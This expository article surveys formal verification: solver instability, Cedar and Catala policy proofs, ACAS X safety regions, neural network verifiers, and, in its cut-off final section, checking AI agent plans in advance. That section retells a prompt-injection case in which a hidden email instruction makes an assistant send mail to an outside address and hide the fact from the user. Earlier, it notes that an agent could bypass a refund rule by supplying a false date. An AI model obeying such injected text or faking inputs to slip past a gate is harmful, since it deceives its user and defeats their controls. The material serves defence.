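*Nonlinear arithmetic* multiplies or divides unknowns by each other. A 2% fee is linear because it multiplies the amount by a constant, but converting a bill at the day's exchange rate is nonlinear because it multiplies two unknowns. No algorithm can decide every nonlinear problem over whole numbers. Lecture slides on Z3, the solver that Dafny and Verus use, classify even linear integer arithmetic as NP-complete, so hard cases may be slow. According to *Integers*, a page of the Verus guide, Verus cannot even use the fact that x × y = y × x in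 its default mode. The programmer can cite that fact from a library or switch on a nonlinear mode, which is off by default because it is unpredictable.

The solver may also run out of time. Verus' *SMT solving and automation* explains that Verus limits the solver's work by a measure that does not depend on the computer's speed, and treats reaching the limit as a failure. Such a failure does not show whether the program is wrong or merely hard to verify.

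### Proofs that break after small edits

A working proof can fail after an unrelated change, such as renaming a variable. Researchers call this *instability*. It arises because solvers search using rules of thumb that can depend on irrelevant details. Shah and colleagues report that an upgrade of Z3 broke proofs in Verus's standard library, its tests and six other projects.

Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured solver instability by shuffling the order of statements in queries, which does not change their meaning. Depending on the solver and the source of the queries, between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, meaning their solving times varied widely or only some of the shuffled versions finished in time. Among queries chosen for their difficulty, up to 29% were unstable. A large project may send a solver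 thousands of queries, so even a low rate of instability can interrupt work regularly.

Some of this instability is avoidable. Each use of a general statement can trigger another, so solvers limit the length of these chains to keep them from running forever. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, found that the measured length could depend on the order of the search, so the solver sometimes gave up on a proof that it would otherwise have found. They corrected the measurement in Z3 5.0 and tested the fix on 5,500 variants of queries from a collection known for instability. The number of variants on which Z3 gave up fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts only fell from 1,813 to 1,779.

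*Incremental Proof Development in Dafny with Module-Based Induction* (Ho and Pit-Claudel, 2024) contrasts Dafny with Coq, now called Rocq. A broken proof in Coq stops early and shows the programmer which statement remains to be proved. Dafny proofs tend to become slower with successive edits until they time out, often with little indication of the cause.

Automation also enlarges the trusted base. According to Shah and colleagues, Z3 has about 519,000 lines of code, researchers have found bugs in existing solvers, and program verifiers do not check the solvers' proofs. On a set of Dafny queries, Z3 solved 98.0% within a minute, but only 66.5% when it also had to produce proofs.

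Shah and colleagues therefore built Sundance, a solver of about 13,600 lines that produces a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer. They tested it on Verus queries of the types it supports, excluding any they had used during development. Sundance solved 90.2% of these within a minute, compared with 99.8% for Z3 without proofs. The comparison favours Z3, because developers had already used it to verify the projects the queries came from. A separate program confirmed all of Sundance's proofs except one, on which it timed out. However, this program relies on other SMT solvers for some steps.

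### Model checking

A *model checker* explores the states a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. The programmer does not have to find an invariant. If the checker finds such a state, it returns the steps that led to it. It can also check rules about order, such as requiring approval before payment.

Model checking works well when there are few states. If the account's total is a whole number of euros from 0 to 2,000, there are only 2,001 possible totals. But if the system also tracks 20 bills, each waiting, approved or paid, the bills alone have 3²⁰ possible combinations, or about 3.5 billion. With 40 bills, there are about 12 quintillion. Model checkers can often treat many states as a group instead of listing them, but many large systems still have too many states for them to check.

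Bounded model checkers search only up to a set number of steps, often using an SMT solver. The faulty rule from earlier only caps each payment at 500 euros. With fees, three payments come to at most 1,545 euros, so a search limited to three payments finds nothing wrong. Extending the search to four payments reveals a sequence that costs 2,060 euros.

### The methods compared

All five methods in the table depend on the specification being right. The last column lists what else one has to trust.

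| Method | What it can state | What is automatic | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary types (Haskell, Rust) | An amount is a number, not a date | Almost everything | Type checker and compiler |
| Refinement types (Liquid Haskell) | A payment fits the remaining budget | Most proofs, once the programmer has written the types | Checker, SMT solver, compiler and any `assume` signatures |
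| Automated verifiers (Dafny, Verus) | Preconditions and postconditions, including statements about all entries of a list | Many proofs, but the programmer supplies loop invariants and hints | Verifier, SMT solver, compiler and any unproved axioms |
| Model checkers | Rules about the states and the order of steps in a finite model, or up to a fixed number of steps | The whole search, if it finishes | Model checker and the model's match with the real system |
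| Full dependent types (Lean, Rocq) | Practically any property of a program | Proof checking and some proof search, while people or AI models write the rest | Kernel and, for running the program, compiler |

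## Decision rules written as verified programs

Proof applies most directly to decisions already written down as exact rules. Researchers have proved theorems about software for three such decisions: whether a user may open a file, how much benefit a family receives, and whether a pilot should climb to avoid another aircraft. The main theorems for access control and benefits concern the language in which people write the rules, while those for aircraft concern the distance between two planes.

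### Permit and forbid rules in Cedar

Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. An application sends Cedar's engine a request that names a person or program (the principal), an action and a resource, along with details such as an amount. The engine returns "allow" or "deny". Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues report in *Cedar* (2024) that AWS uses the language at scale in its own products. AWS has also published the code. In October 2025 the CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, accepted Cedar at its entry level.

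Two Cedar policies for the payment account might look like this, with suppliers as the resources:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource)
when { resource.approved && context.amount <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource)
when { resource.disputed };
```

The engine allows a request that satisfies at least one `permit` policy and no `forbid` policy. It therefore allows a payment of 300 euros to an approved supplier, unless the account's owner is in a dispute with that supplier. It denies a payment of 580 euros because no `permit` policy covers it.

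A spelling mistake in a `forbid` policy can be dangerous. If the second policy mentioned `resource.disputd`, its evaluation would fail. Because the engine ignores policies that fail, it would then allow payments to suppliers in dispute. Cedar's validator catches such mistakes in advance by comparing the policies with a schema, which describes the application's data.

### What the developers proved in Lean

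Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a model of the engine and the validator in Lean. The central decision takes only a few lines. This simplified version starts from two lists, the `permit` policies and the `forbid` policies that a request satisfies:

```
def authorize (permits forbids : List Policy) : Decision :=
  if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty then .allow else .deny

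theorem forbid_wins (permits forbids : List Policy)
    (h : forbids.isEmpty = false) :
    authorize permits forbids = .deny := by
  simp [authorize, h]
```

According to the theorem, a single satisfied `forbid` policy leads to a denial, whatever the `permit` policies allow.

The developers proved seven properties of the full model. Besides the priority of `forbid`, they proved that the engine denies a request by default and allows it only if some `permit` policy applies. Reordering or duplicating policies does not change the decision. To save time, the engine can skip policies that do not concern the request without changing its decision. Every function terminates. A policy that the validator accepts never causes a type error, as long as the data match the schema. The proofs about the validator take up 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof.

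Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator. One made it run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed this bug because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

### Testing the production code against the model

The engine that AWS runs in production is a separate program in Rust. The Lean model has about 1,700 lines and the Rust code about 15,700, partly because the Rust code includes optimisations, error messages and a parser. The developers test, rather than prove, that the two agree. Disselkoen and colleagues judged in 2024 that the tools for verifying Rust could not yet handle enough of the language. They also decided against running Lean code in production, because few developers know Lean and it lacks many useful libraries. The Lean engine was fast enough, taking a median of 6 microseconds per decision in their tests, compared with 10 for the Rust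 engine.

Every day, a testing program spends six hours on each property it checks. For most properties, it generates millions of random policies, requests and sets of data, gives each input to both programs, and reports any difference. For parts without a model, such as the parser, it checks simpler properties, for example that printing a policy as text and reading it back gives the same policy.

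These tests had found 21 bugs by 2024, ten of them through comparison with the model. Sometimes the model was wrong, as when it rejected a valid form of internet address. Once, the two programs disagreed about the length of a piece of text, because length can be counted in bytes or in several kinds of character. The developers concluded that the length feature would confuse users and removed it.

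The tests also missed bugs. In one, the Rust engine wrongly implemented `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group. Many access rules depend on this operator. The Lean proofs could not reveal the bug because they cover different code.

Other errors arise outside both programs. NIST's *CVE-2026-55772 Detail*, published in July 2026, describes a flaw in Cedar's Java library. The library sends requests to the Rust engine in a text format that reserves certain names for references to users and resources, but it did not stop applications from using those names in ordinary data. If an attacker could choose the names and a policy used the data, the engine might mistake the data for a reference to a user or resource.

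### Proofs about a particular policy

The seven theorems hold for any set of policies, including bad ones. Under Cedar's security guide, the developers are responsible for making sure the engine evaluates policies correctly, and users are responsible for writing the right policies.

Cedar's analysis tools translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver. To compare two versions of a policy, the solver searches for a request that one version allows and the other denies. If no such request exists, the versions are equivalent.

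AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop that discounts orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Somebody then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which it didn't before, although the added condition may look stricter. Cedar's analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive, but the shop still has to decide whether it wanted that.

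An error in the translation to formulas could make such a report wrong. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) therefore proves in Lean that five of these analyses are correct, assuming that the SMT solver is. If an analysis reports that a policy denies every request, then the policy does so, and any counterexample is a real request that the policy allows. As with the engine, AWS runs a Rust version in production and tests it daily against the Lean version. Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications from Cedar's developers and found possible mistakes in three, such as redundant policies.

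Google released a solver-based tool for its own policy language, CEL, in August 2026. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents the tool as a way to check policies written by AI agents.

### Cedar as a gate for AI agents

AWS also uses Cedar in AgentCore, its service for running AI agents. A gate blocks every tool call that the Cedar policies do not permit, and hides from the agent any tool that the policies would always deny. AWS recommends treating the language model as an untrusted actor.

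The guarantee depends on where the facts in a request come from. In one of AWS's examples, a customer's status comes from a login token that the model cannot alter. Another policy forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but takes that date from the tool call, which the model writes. The model could therefore bypass the rule by supplying a false date, unless another component checked the date against the shop's records.

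Cedar also evaluates each request separately. A policy can cap each payment at 500 euros, but it can enforce the account's total limit of 2,000 euros only if the application supplies the total so far. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, an August 2026 extension whose policies can refer to the agent's earlier calls. These policies can require an earlier approval or keep a running total.

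Running totals are easy to get wrong when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose the cap is 5,000 dollars and three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive together. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, for a total of 6,000 dollars, because none has completed yet. Changing one word, so that the policy adds up requested transfers, makes it deny the third. The budget theorem in Lean avoided this problem by assuming that the program handles one request at a time.

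Dogwood allows conditions about the past, but Cedar's analysis tools do not work on them, so they cannot check the running total for mistakes like the one above. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each condition can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and each new session starts a new count. An agent that could open new sessions at will could therefore spend the full 2,000 euros in each one.

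### General rules and exceptions in Catala

Laws on taxes and benefits are often calculations written in prose, and errors in the software that implements them can affect many people. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) gives the example of the US pandemic relief payments, where nearly a million Americans received the wrong amount or nothing because of a faulty implementation.

Merigoux and colleagues worked with lawyers to design Catala, a programming language intended to make such errors less likely. Each paragraph of a law appears in the program next to the code that implements it, so a lawyer and a programmer can read the two together. The main difficulty is that laws usually state a general rule first and add the exceptions later, sometimes several pages on, whereas an ordinary program would typically test for the exceptions first.

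Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, exempts some of the profit from selling a home. The general limit is $250,000, but a later paragraph raises it to $500,000 for married couples who meet certain conditions. In simplified form, the Catala code follows the same order:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition couple_qualifies
  consequence equals $500,000
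```

If an eligible single person makes a profit of $300,000, the program exempts $250,000 and leaves $50,000 taxable. For an eligible couple, it exempts the whole profit.

Catala checks the exceptions first when it calculates a value. If exactly one applies, Catala uses it. If none applies, Catala uses the general rule. If two apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error. Without the word `exception` in the code above, a qualifying couple would trigger this error because both definitions would apply. Such a conflict may come from a programmer's mistake or a flaw in the law. Exceptions can have their own exceptions, as they do in real laws.

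Writing the code forces people to settle questions that the law leaves implicit. Section 121 requires the seller to have owned and lived in the home for two of the last five years. The programmer has to decide how many days make two years (730, according to a regulation) and whether the periods of ownership and residence must overlap (they need not).

### What is proved about Catala

Catala's compiler translates these definitions into ordinary code. The main theorem about Catala, which Merigoux and colleagues proved in F*, is that the most delicate step of this translation preserves the types and results of programs. The proof took about a month and 3,500 lines. It covers the rules for general cases and exceptions, so a correct implementation of this step could not silently change which exception takes precedence.

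The compiler that people use is a separate program. Its version of this step is about 100 lines long, and the developers compared it with the verified version by reading the two side by side. This comparison is weaker evidence than Cedar's daily tests, although 100 lines are much easier to compare by eye than 15,000.

Catala's formal description also leaves out date calculations, according to *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024). These can be ambiguous, since one month after 31 January could be the last day of February or the first of March. By default, Catala's interpreter now stops when it would have to round a date. The programmer can choose a rounding rule instead, and should justify the choice with a legal source.

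None of this shows that a Catala program matches the law. Merigoux and colleagues tested how well lawyers can judge this by showing part of the Section 121 code to 18 law students who had never programmed. They had secretly reversed one comparison, replacing "at least" with "at most" or vice versa. After two hours of instruction and questions, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of them had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues found this encouraging for such a short course, but five students had approved an incorrect program.

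### Errors in benefit programs

Merigoux and colleagues also wrote a Catala program for French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. They compared its results with those of the official online simulator on some test cases and found no differences. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they read its source code, which is part of a public project called OpenFisca. They found that the code wrongly applied the income cap on these benefits to families with one child in France's overseas territories. The code was corrected after they reported the error.

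People found the error by working through the law article by article and then reading someone else's code closely, without any help from the theorem about the compiler. A proof assistant often helps in a similar way, by making its users spell out every case.

*CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that automatically searches Catala programs for inputs on which no rule applies or two exceptions conflict. Its developers expected to find few such errors in existing programs, which they considered mature, so they made 20 versions of a French housing benefits program, each with a planted error. The tool took 0.55 seconds on average to find the error. It would not detect that a programmer had left out an exception if the general rule still gave an answer, as happened in OpenFisca.

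Catala began as a research project at Inria, and OCaml's *package catala* warned that the compiler in an early release was unstable. The family benefits program now powers an online simulator, and the housing benefits program was the largest in Catala as of 2024. According to COHUBICOL's *Catala*, the main focus is French tax law. The French tax authority calculates income tax with a system built around a custom language from 1990, and *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* explains that this system has become increasingly hard to maintain.

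### Safe regions for aircraft

Cedar's theorems end with the decision to allow or deny a request, but collision avoidance has to be judged by what happens after the decision. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, which uses a large table to advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A direct proof about this table is infeasible, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), because it would have to consider at least half a trillion cases.

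Researchers worked out *safe regions*, the situations in which a given piece of advice prevents a collision. They model an encounter between two aircraft as a *hybrid system*, which combines discrete decisions, such as advice to climb, with continuous motion. The proofs use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for such systems. As *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) explains, the model surrounds one aircraft with a zone shaped like a hockey puck, which the other must not enter. The model views the encounter from the side, using one horizontal and one vertical distance.

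A simplified example shows how to find a safe region. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and approach each other at 800 feet per second. The puck extends 500 feet to each side and 100 feet up and down. The system advises one pilot to climb, and 5 seconds later that aircraft starts climbing at 25 feet per second while the other flies level. It needs 4 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the advice is safe if more than 9 seconds remain before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet. In 9 seconds the aircraft come 7,200 feet closer, so the starting distance must be more than 7,700 feet.

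This condition can be written in two ways. The first requires that at every future moment the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically. This expresses the goal directly, but an onboard computer would have to consider every future moment. The second, "the distance is more than 7,700 feet", needs only one comparison. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes the same contrast for the real system, where the first kind of formula makes the safety proof simpler and the second is fast enough for an actual controller. The safety theorem is that if the encounter starts in the safe region and meets some initial conditions, no collision occurs in the model.

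### Pilots, other aircraft and conflicting advice

The safe region depends on the pilot's reaction time. If the pilot in the example took 8 seconds to react, the required distance would rise from 7,700 to 10,100 feet. At a distance of 9,000 feet, the same advice would prevent a collision for the faster pilot but not for the slower one. The theorem remains true in both cases, but it applies only to pilots who react as quickly as the model assumes.

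The other aircraft's motion matters just as much, but the early proofs assumed that it flies in a straight line. In the example, if both aircraft started climbing at 25 feet per second at the same moment, the vertical distance between them would stay at zero. The 2021 work therefore models the encounter as a *hybrid game*, in which each aircraft can make its own decisions. This is closer to a real encounter, where nobody knows in advance what the other pilot will do.

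Safe regions can also reveal bad advice in the table. One looks up the advice for a situation and checks whether the situation lies in the safe region for that advice. This works because the table lists its advice explicitly, unlike the neural networks that some researchers have trained to replace it. When Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with an actual version of ACAS X in 2015, they found cases in which the system's advice conflicted with their safety theorem.

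Such a conflict does not always mean that the aircraft would collide. The simplest safe region contains only situations in which the first piece of advice is enough to prevent a collision. Outside it, the system might still prevent one by changing its advice a few seconds later. Engineers therefore need to examine each conflict more closely, but they know exactly which situations these are.

The first proof for ACAS X took hundreds of hours of human work. The 2022 method automatically derives the second, faster kind of formula from the aircraft's path, so the analysis would be easier to repeat when the assumptions change.

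### Correct programs and mistaken rules

The ACAS X theorem comes closest to the outcome people care about, because nearly everyone agrees that aircraft should not collide. Access rules and benefit laws have no agreed outcome like this. If a shop's policy unfairly forbids refunds to a group of customers, Cedar's theorem about `forbid` guarantees that the engine will refuse every customer in that group. Cedar's analysis could prove that the policy affects exactly this group, but someone would have to recognise that as a problem.

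In 2015 France reduced family benefits for wealthier households. A Catala program can calculate the reduced amounts correctly, but whether the reform was fair is a political question. If a law excludes a family by mistake, a program that follows the law will exclude that family too, whereas an official with some discretion might make an exception.

Layman Allen recognised this limit in some of the earliest work on logic and law. In 1956 he proposed using symbolic logic to remove ambiguity from legal texts. As Merigoux and colleagues recount, he also held that courts should keep some of their power to fill gaps in legislation.

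## What can be proved about a neural network

Cedar policies and Catala programs spell out their rules, so a proof can follow them line by line. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. In Lean, a network that reads five measurements and scores five possible pieces of advice might have this type:

```
advise : Vect Float 5 → Vect Float 5
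```

The checker confirms that five numbers go in and five come out. If somebody set every weight to zero, the program would still pass, because the weights are data and the type does not constrain their values.

A richer type could specify what the advice must be, but for most learned models nobody can write that specification. No formula defines which pictures show a stop sign or which invoices are genuine, and a programmer who had one would have little need for the network. Researchers therefore prove narrower statements, mostly about small regions of inputs or about networks whose inputs are physical measurements.

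### Local robustness

According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the most widely studied property is *local robustness*. Take an input x₀ whose correct class is c. A network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if it meets this condition:

for every input x, if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then the network assigns x to class c.

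For an image, each xᵢ is the brightness of one colour in one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 with 255 steps. A radius of 1/255 lets every value move by one step. Nobody has to define a stop sign, because a person has already labelled the original picture. Testing every combination is infeasible even for an image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values. Each value can go up, go down or stay the same, so the number of combinations has 1,466 digits. But the region covers only very small changes to the original picture, so a photograph of the same sign from a different angle lies outside it.

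### From input intervals to output bounds

Suppose a toy network decides whether a person should review a bill. Its only input, x, measures how unusual the bill looks, and it asks for a review if its output y is positive. It has two neurons, both of which use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)
- y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

For x = 1, the output is 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the result is a review. The simplest method for trying to prove this for every x from 0 to 2 is *interval bound propagation*, which calculates a range for each neuron in turn. The first neuron's value is between 0 and 2. The second neuron's input is between −1 and 1, so its value is between 0 and 1. The network's output is therefore at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. This range contains every possible output, but it also contains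 negative numbers, so the method does not prove that the result is always a review.

The true minimum is 0.5. The bound of −0.5 combines h₁ = 0, which requires x = 0, with h₂ = 1, which requires x = 2. The method does not keep track of the fact that both neurons have the same input x.

Such losses multiply with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1, where one layer calculates their sum and difference and the next adds the two results. The answer is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. If a network repeated this pair of layers ten times, with the second layer also subtracting the two results, the final interval would be 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

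A more precise method, CROWN, bounds each neuron by a formula in the original input. In the toy network, h₁ equals x over the whole range, and h₂ is at most x/2, the straight line between its values at the two ends. So y is at least x − x/2 + 0.5, which is never below 0.5, and the proof succeeds. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's bounds with plain intervals. This changed the output bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer test network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

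### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Interval propagation and CROWN are *incomplete*, meaning they may fail to prove a true property. Apart from bugs and rounding errors, they never prove a false one. A *complete* verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample. In the toy network, the second neuron is either off (x ≤ 1), so y = x + 0.5, or on (x > 1), so y = 1.5. In both cases y is positive.

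Each undecided neuron can be on or off, so n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Good bounds reduce the number of cases by showing that many neurons are always on or always off.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, became known for its use on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, whereas earlier verifiers had handled only a single layer of 10 to 20.

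The inputs are quantities such as the aircraft's speed and course, so engineers can write properties that cover whole regions of the sky rather than just the surroundings of one example. Katz and colleagues proved that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close enough and on a collision course. This result is weaker than the theorem about safe regions because it concerns only a single piece of advice. A network could satisfy it and still steer two aircraft into each other through a series of turns.

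The ACAS Xu questions are still a standard test. Some originally took days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers now answer all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They prove that the network has the property in 139 cases and find a counterexample in the other 47.

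### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition's winner, a verifier called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Second place, with 3,108, went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The winner's results on six of the 24 groups of questions show how much depends on the type of network:

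| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

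VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, but its 18 proofs cover only 18 small regions, some of which allow changes to a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify for their size. The two in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The benchmark's designers had removed the easiest questions, so the score of 123 out of 200 looks worse than it is. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that result is hard to assess. The designers had also removed images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

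Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list a network that classifies 83.5% of small test images correctly and is provably robust on 66.0% when each colour value may change by up to two steps. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to eight steps, classifies 57.2% correctly and is provably robust on 35.5%.

The sentence classifiers come closest to the problem of an agent that reads email. They must recognise, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies those numbers. The designers rephrased each sentence in many ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and checked whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof covers only the small network. Nobody has proved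 anything about the language model, so it may place a new paraphrase outside the box.

Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but networks round their numbers, so a result close to the boundary may not hold for the network as it runs. The organisers want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a program and proved it sound in the proof assistant Imandra (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*).

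### Vehicle and proofs about the whole system

A network property becomes more useful when it supports a theorem about the system around the network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, make this connection with Vehicle, a specification language with a dependently typed core. In their main example, a car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, a network reads the car's last two measured positions and adjusts its sideways velocity. Slightly shortened, the specification is:

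```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

safeInput x  = -3.25 <= x ! 0 <= 3.25 and -3.25 <= x ! 1 <= 3.25
safeOutput x = -1.25 < controller x ! 0 + 2 * (x ! 0) - (x ! 1) < 1.25

@property
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

Here `x ! 0` is the latest reading and `x ! 1` is the previous one. The types include the number of inputs and outputs, so a reference to a third reading would be a type error. The property requires the network's output to stay within 1.25 of an ideal response, which is the previous reading minus twice the latest.

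This is enough to keep the car on the road if the wind changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Most terms cancel when the network's output is substituted into the equations of motion. The car's next distance from the centre line is the change in the wind, minus twice the latest sensor error, plus the previous sensor error, plus the network's deviation from the ideal response. That comes to less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3, so the car is still on the road if the road extends 3 units to each side. The next sensor reading is then at most 3.25, which is within the range the property covers, so the same argument applies to the following step. The bound is therefore an invariant, like the budget limit, and holds for a drive of any length.

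Daggitt and colleagues write the general pattern as

ψ(N) ∧ ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

where N is the network, ψ its property, S the ordinary software, W the model of the physical world, and Φ the safety of the whole system. A network verifier proves the first half. The second half is an ordinary proof in a proof assistant, and because it covers every function f with the property, it never mentions the weights. After retraining the network, the developers have to repeat only the first half.

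The division is also necessary in practice, because merely writing a network down may crash a proof assistant, as Daggitt (2026) warns in slides on Vehicle. Vehicle exports the property to Agda, Rocq, Isabelle or Imandra as a statement that an outside tool has verified, along with a fingerprint of the network file. The trusted base therefore also includes Vehicle and the network verifier. *Vehicle* (2022) acknowledges that specifying a network with exact fractions, when the network calculates with rounded numbers, compromises soundness.

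Daggitt and colleagues have used the method in Rocq to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely in a continuous-time model. But the method needs a ψ that is precise enough for a solver and strong enough for the safety proof. Such a ψ exists for the car because its inputs and outputs are positions and velocities.

### How far this reaches towards language models

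Some proofs cover parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for attention heads, the transformer components that determine how much each token (a word or part of a word) draws on the others. The method can certify that a head gives its highest score to the same token for every change in a set of small changes to its input. The experiments include heads of BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Such a certificate describes one component and does not limit what the model writes. An attacker can also send an email that lies outside the certified set.

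Other researchers bound the probability of a bad answer to one fixed prompt. If 1,000 sampled answers include no harmful one, a standard statistical formula gives 99% confidence that the probability of harm is below about 0.53%. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up their probabilities. The sum is a lower limit on the probability of harm that holds with certainty, so it can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a search that yields both a lower and an upper limit on the probability that an answer satisfies a given constraint. The tree is enormous. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 tokens, and each prompt has its own tree.

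Nazeri and colleagues rely on a word list, another neural network or a human moderator to decide which answers are harmful. A proof that rests on such a judge inherits its mistakes. Faster verifiers would not solve this problem, because it comes from the missing specification, not the size of the model.

None of these results comes close to showing that the neural network in a bill-paying agent will respect a budget whatever text it reads. Some researchers hope to prove whole AI systems safe, which would also require a model of the world the systems act in. Designers who want a guarantee now place it at the gate, where the proof does not depend on the neural network and remains valid when developers retrain or replace it.

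## Checking an agent's program before it runs

A gate that checks tool calls one at a time may block the fourth call after the first three have run, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The agent can instead write a complete program for its task, which a checker accepts or rejects before any tool runs. The main reason to do this is to defend against *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions for an agent in text it will read.

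### How an email hijacks an agent

*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) describes such an attack. A user, Michelle, asks an assistant to summarize her inbox. The assistant has one tool for fetching mail and another for sending it. One email claims that legal compliance requires an external backup of the mailbox. It instructs the assistant to send a summary to an outside address without asking Michelle first, and to leave this email out of its report. The assistant complies, and Michelle sees an ordinary summary of her four other emails.

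The attack works because an ordinary agent runs in a loop, in which the model reads the result of each tool call before choosing the next. Michelle's request and the emails reach the model as text, and current models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. Meijer compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem by strictly separating commands from data.

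### A plan fixed in advance

Meijer applies the same separation to agents. The model sees Michelle's request and the list of tools, but none of her mail, and writes a plan:

1. Fetch the emails and call the result `emails`.
2. Summarise `emails` and call the result `summary`.
3. Return `summary` to the user.

An ordinary program then carries out the steps. The malicious email arrives during step 1, too late to add a step that sends mail. It may still distort the summary that a language model writes in step 2, but that model has no tools, so the worst result is a misleading summary.

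The plan itself can also be unsafe. The model reads the tools' descriptions when it plans, and an attacker might have written in one of them that a copy of everything fetched must be sent to an outside address. Meijer therefore extends "generate then execute" to "generate, verify, then execute". In his example, the company doesn't allow data from the fetching tool (the *source*) to reach the body of an email (the *sink*) addressed to someone outside the company. The checker follows the data from `emails` to `summary` to the outgoing message, and rejects the plan before the fetching tool runs.

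A list of permitted recipients would also stop this attack, but as normalform-ai's *Guardians Synergies* points out, it cannot express a rule that keeps the mailbox's contents out of messages to those recipients.

### A plan with a proof

In a 2026 talk, Meijer showed how a plan could come with a proof in Lean. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026) explains that Lean's usual type for programs with side effects is hard to inspect, so the model instead returns its plan as data, which a checker can take apart step by step. The article's example concerns files. A version for email might look like this, where `staff` is the company's list of addresses:

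```
inductive Plan where
  | finish   : String → Plan
  | readMail : (String → Plan) → Plan
  | sendMail : String → String → Plan → Plan

inductive Safe : Plan → Prop where
  | finish (answer : String) : Safe (.finish answer)
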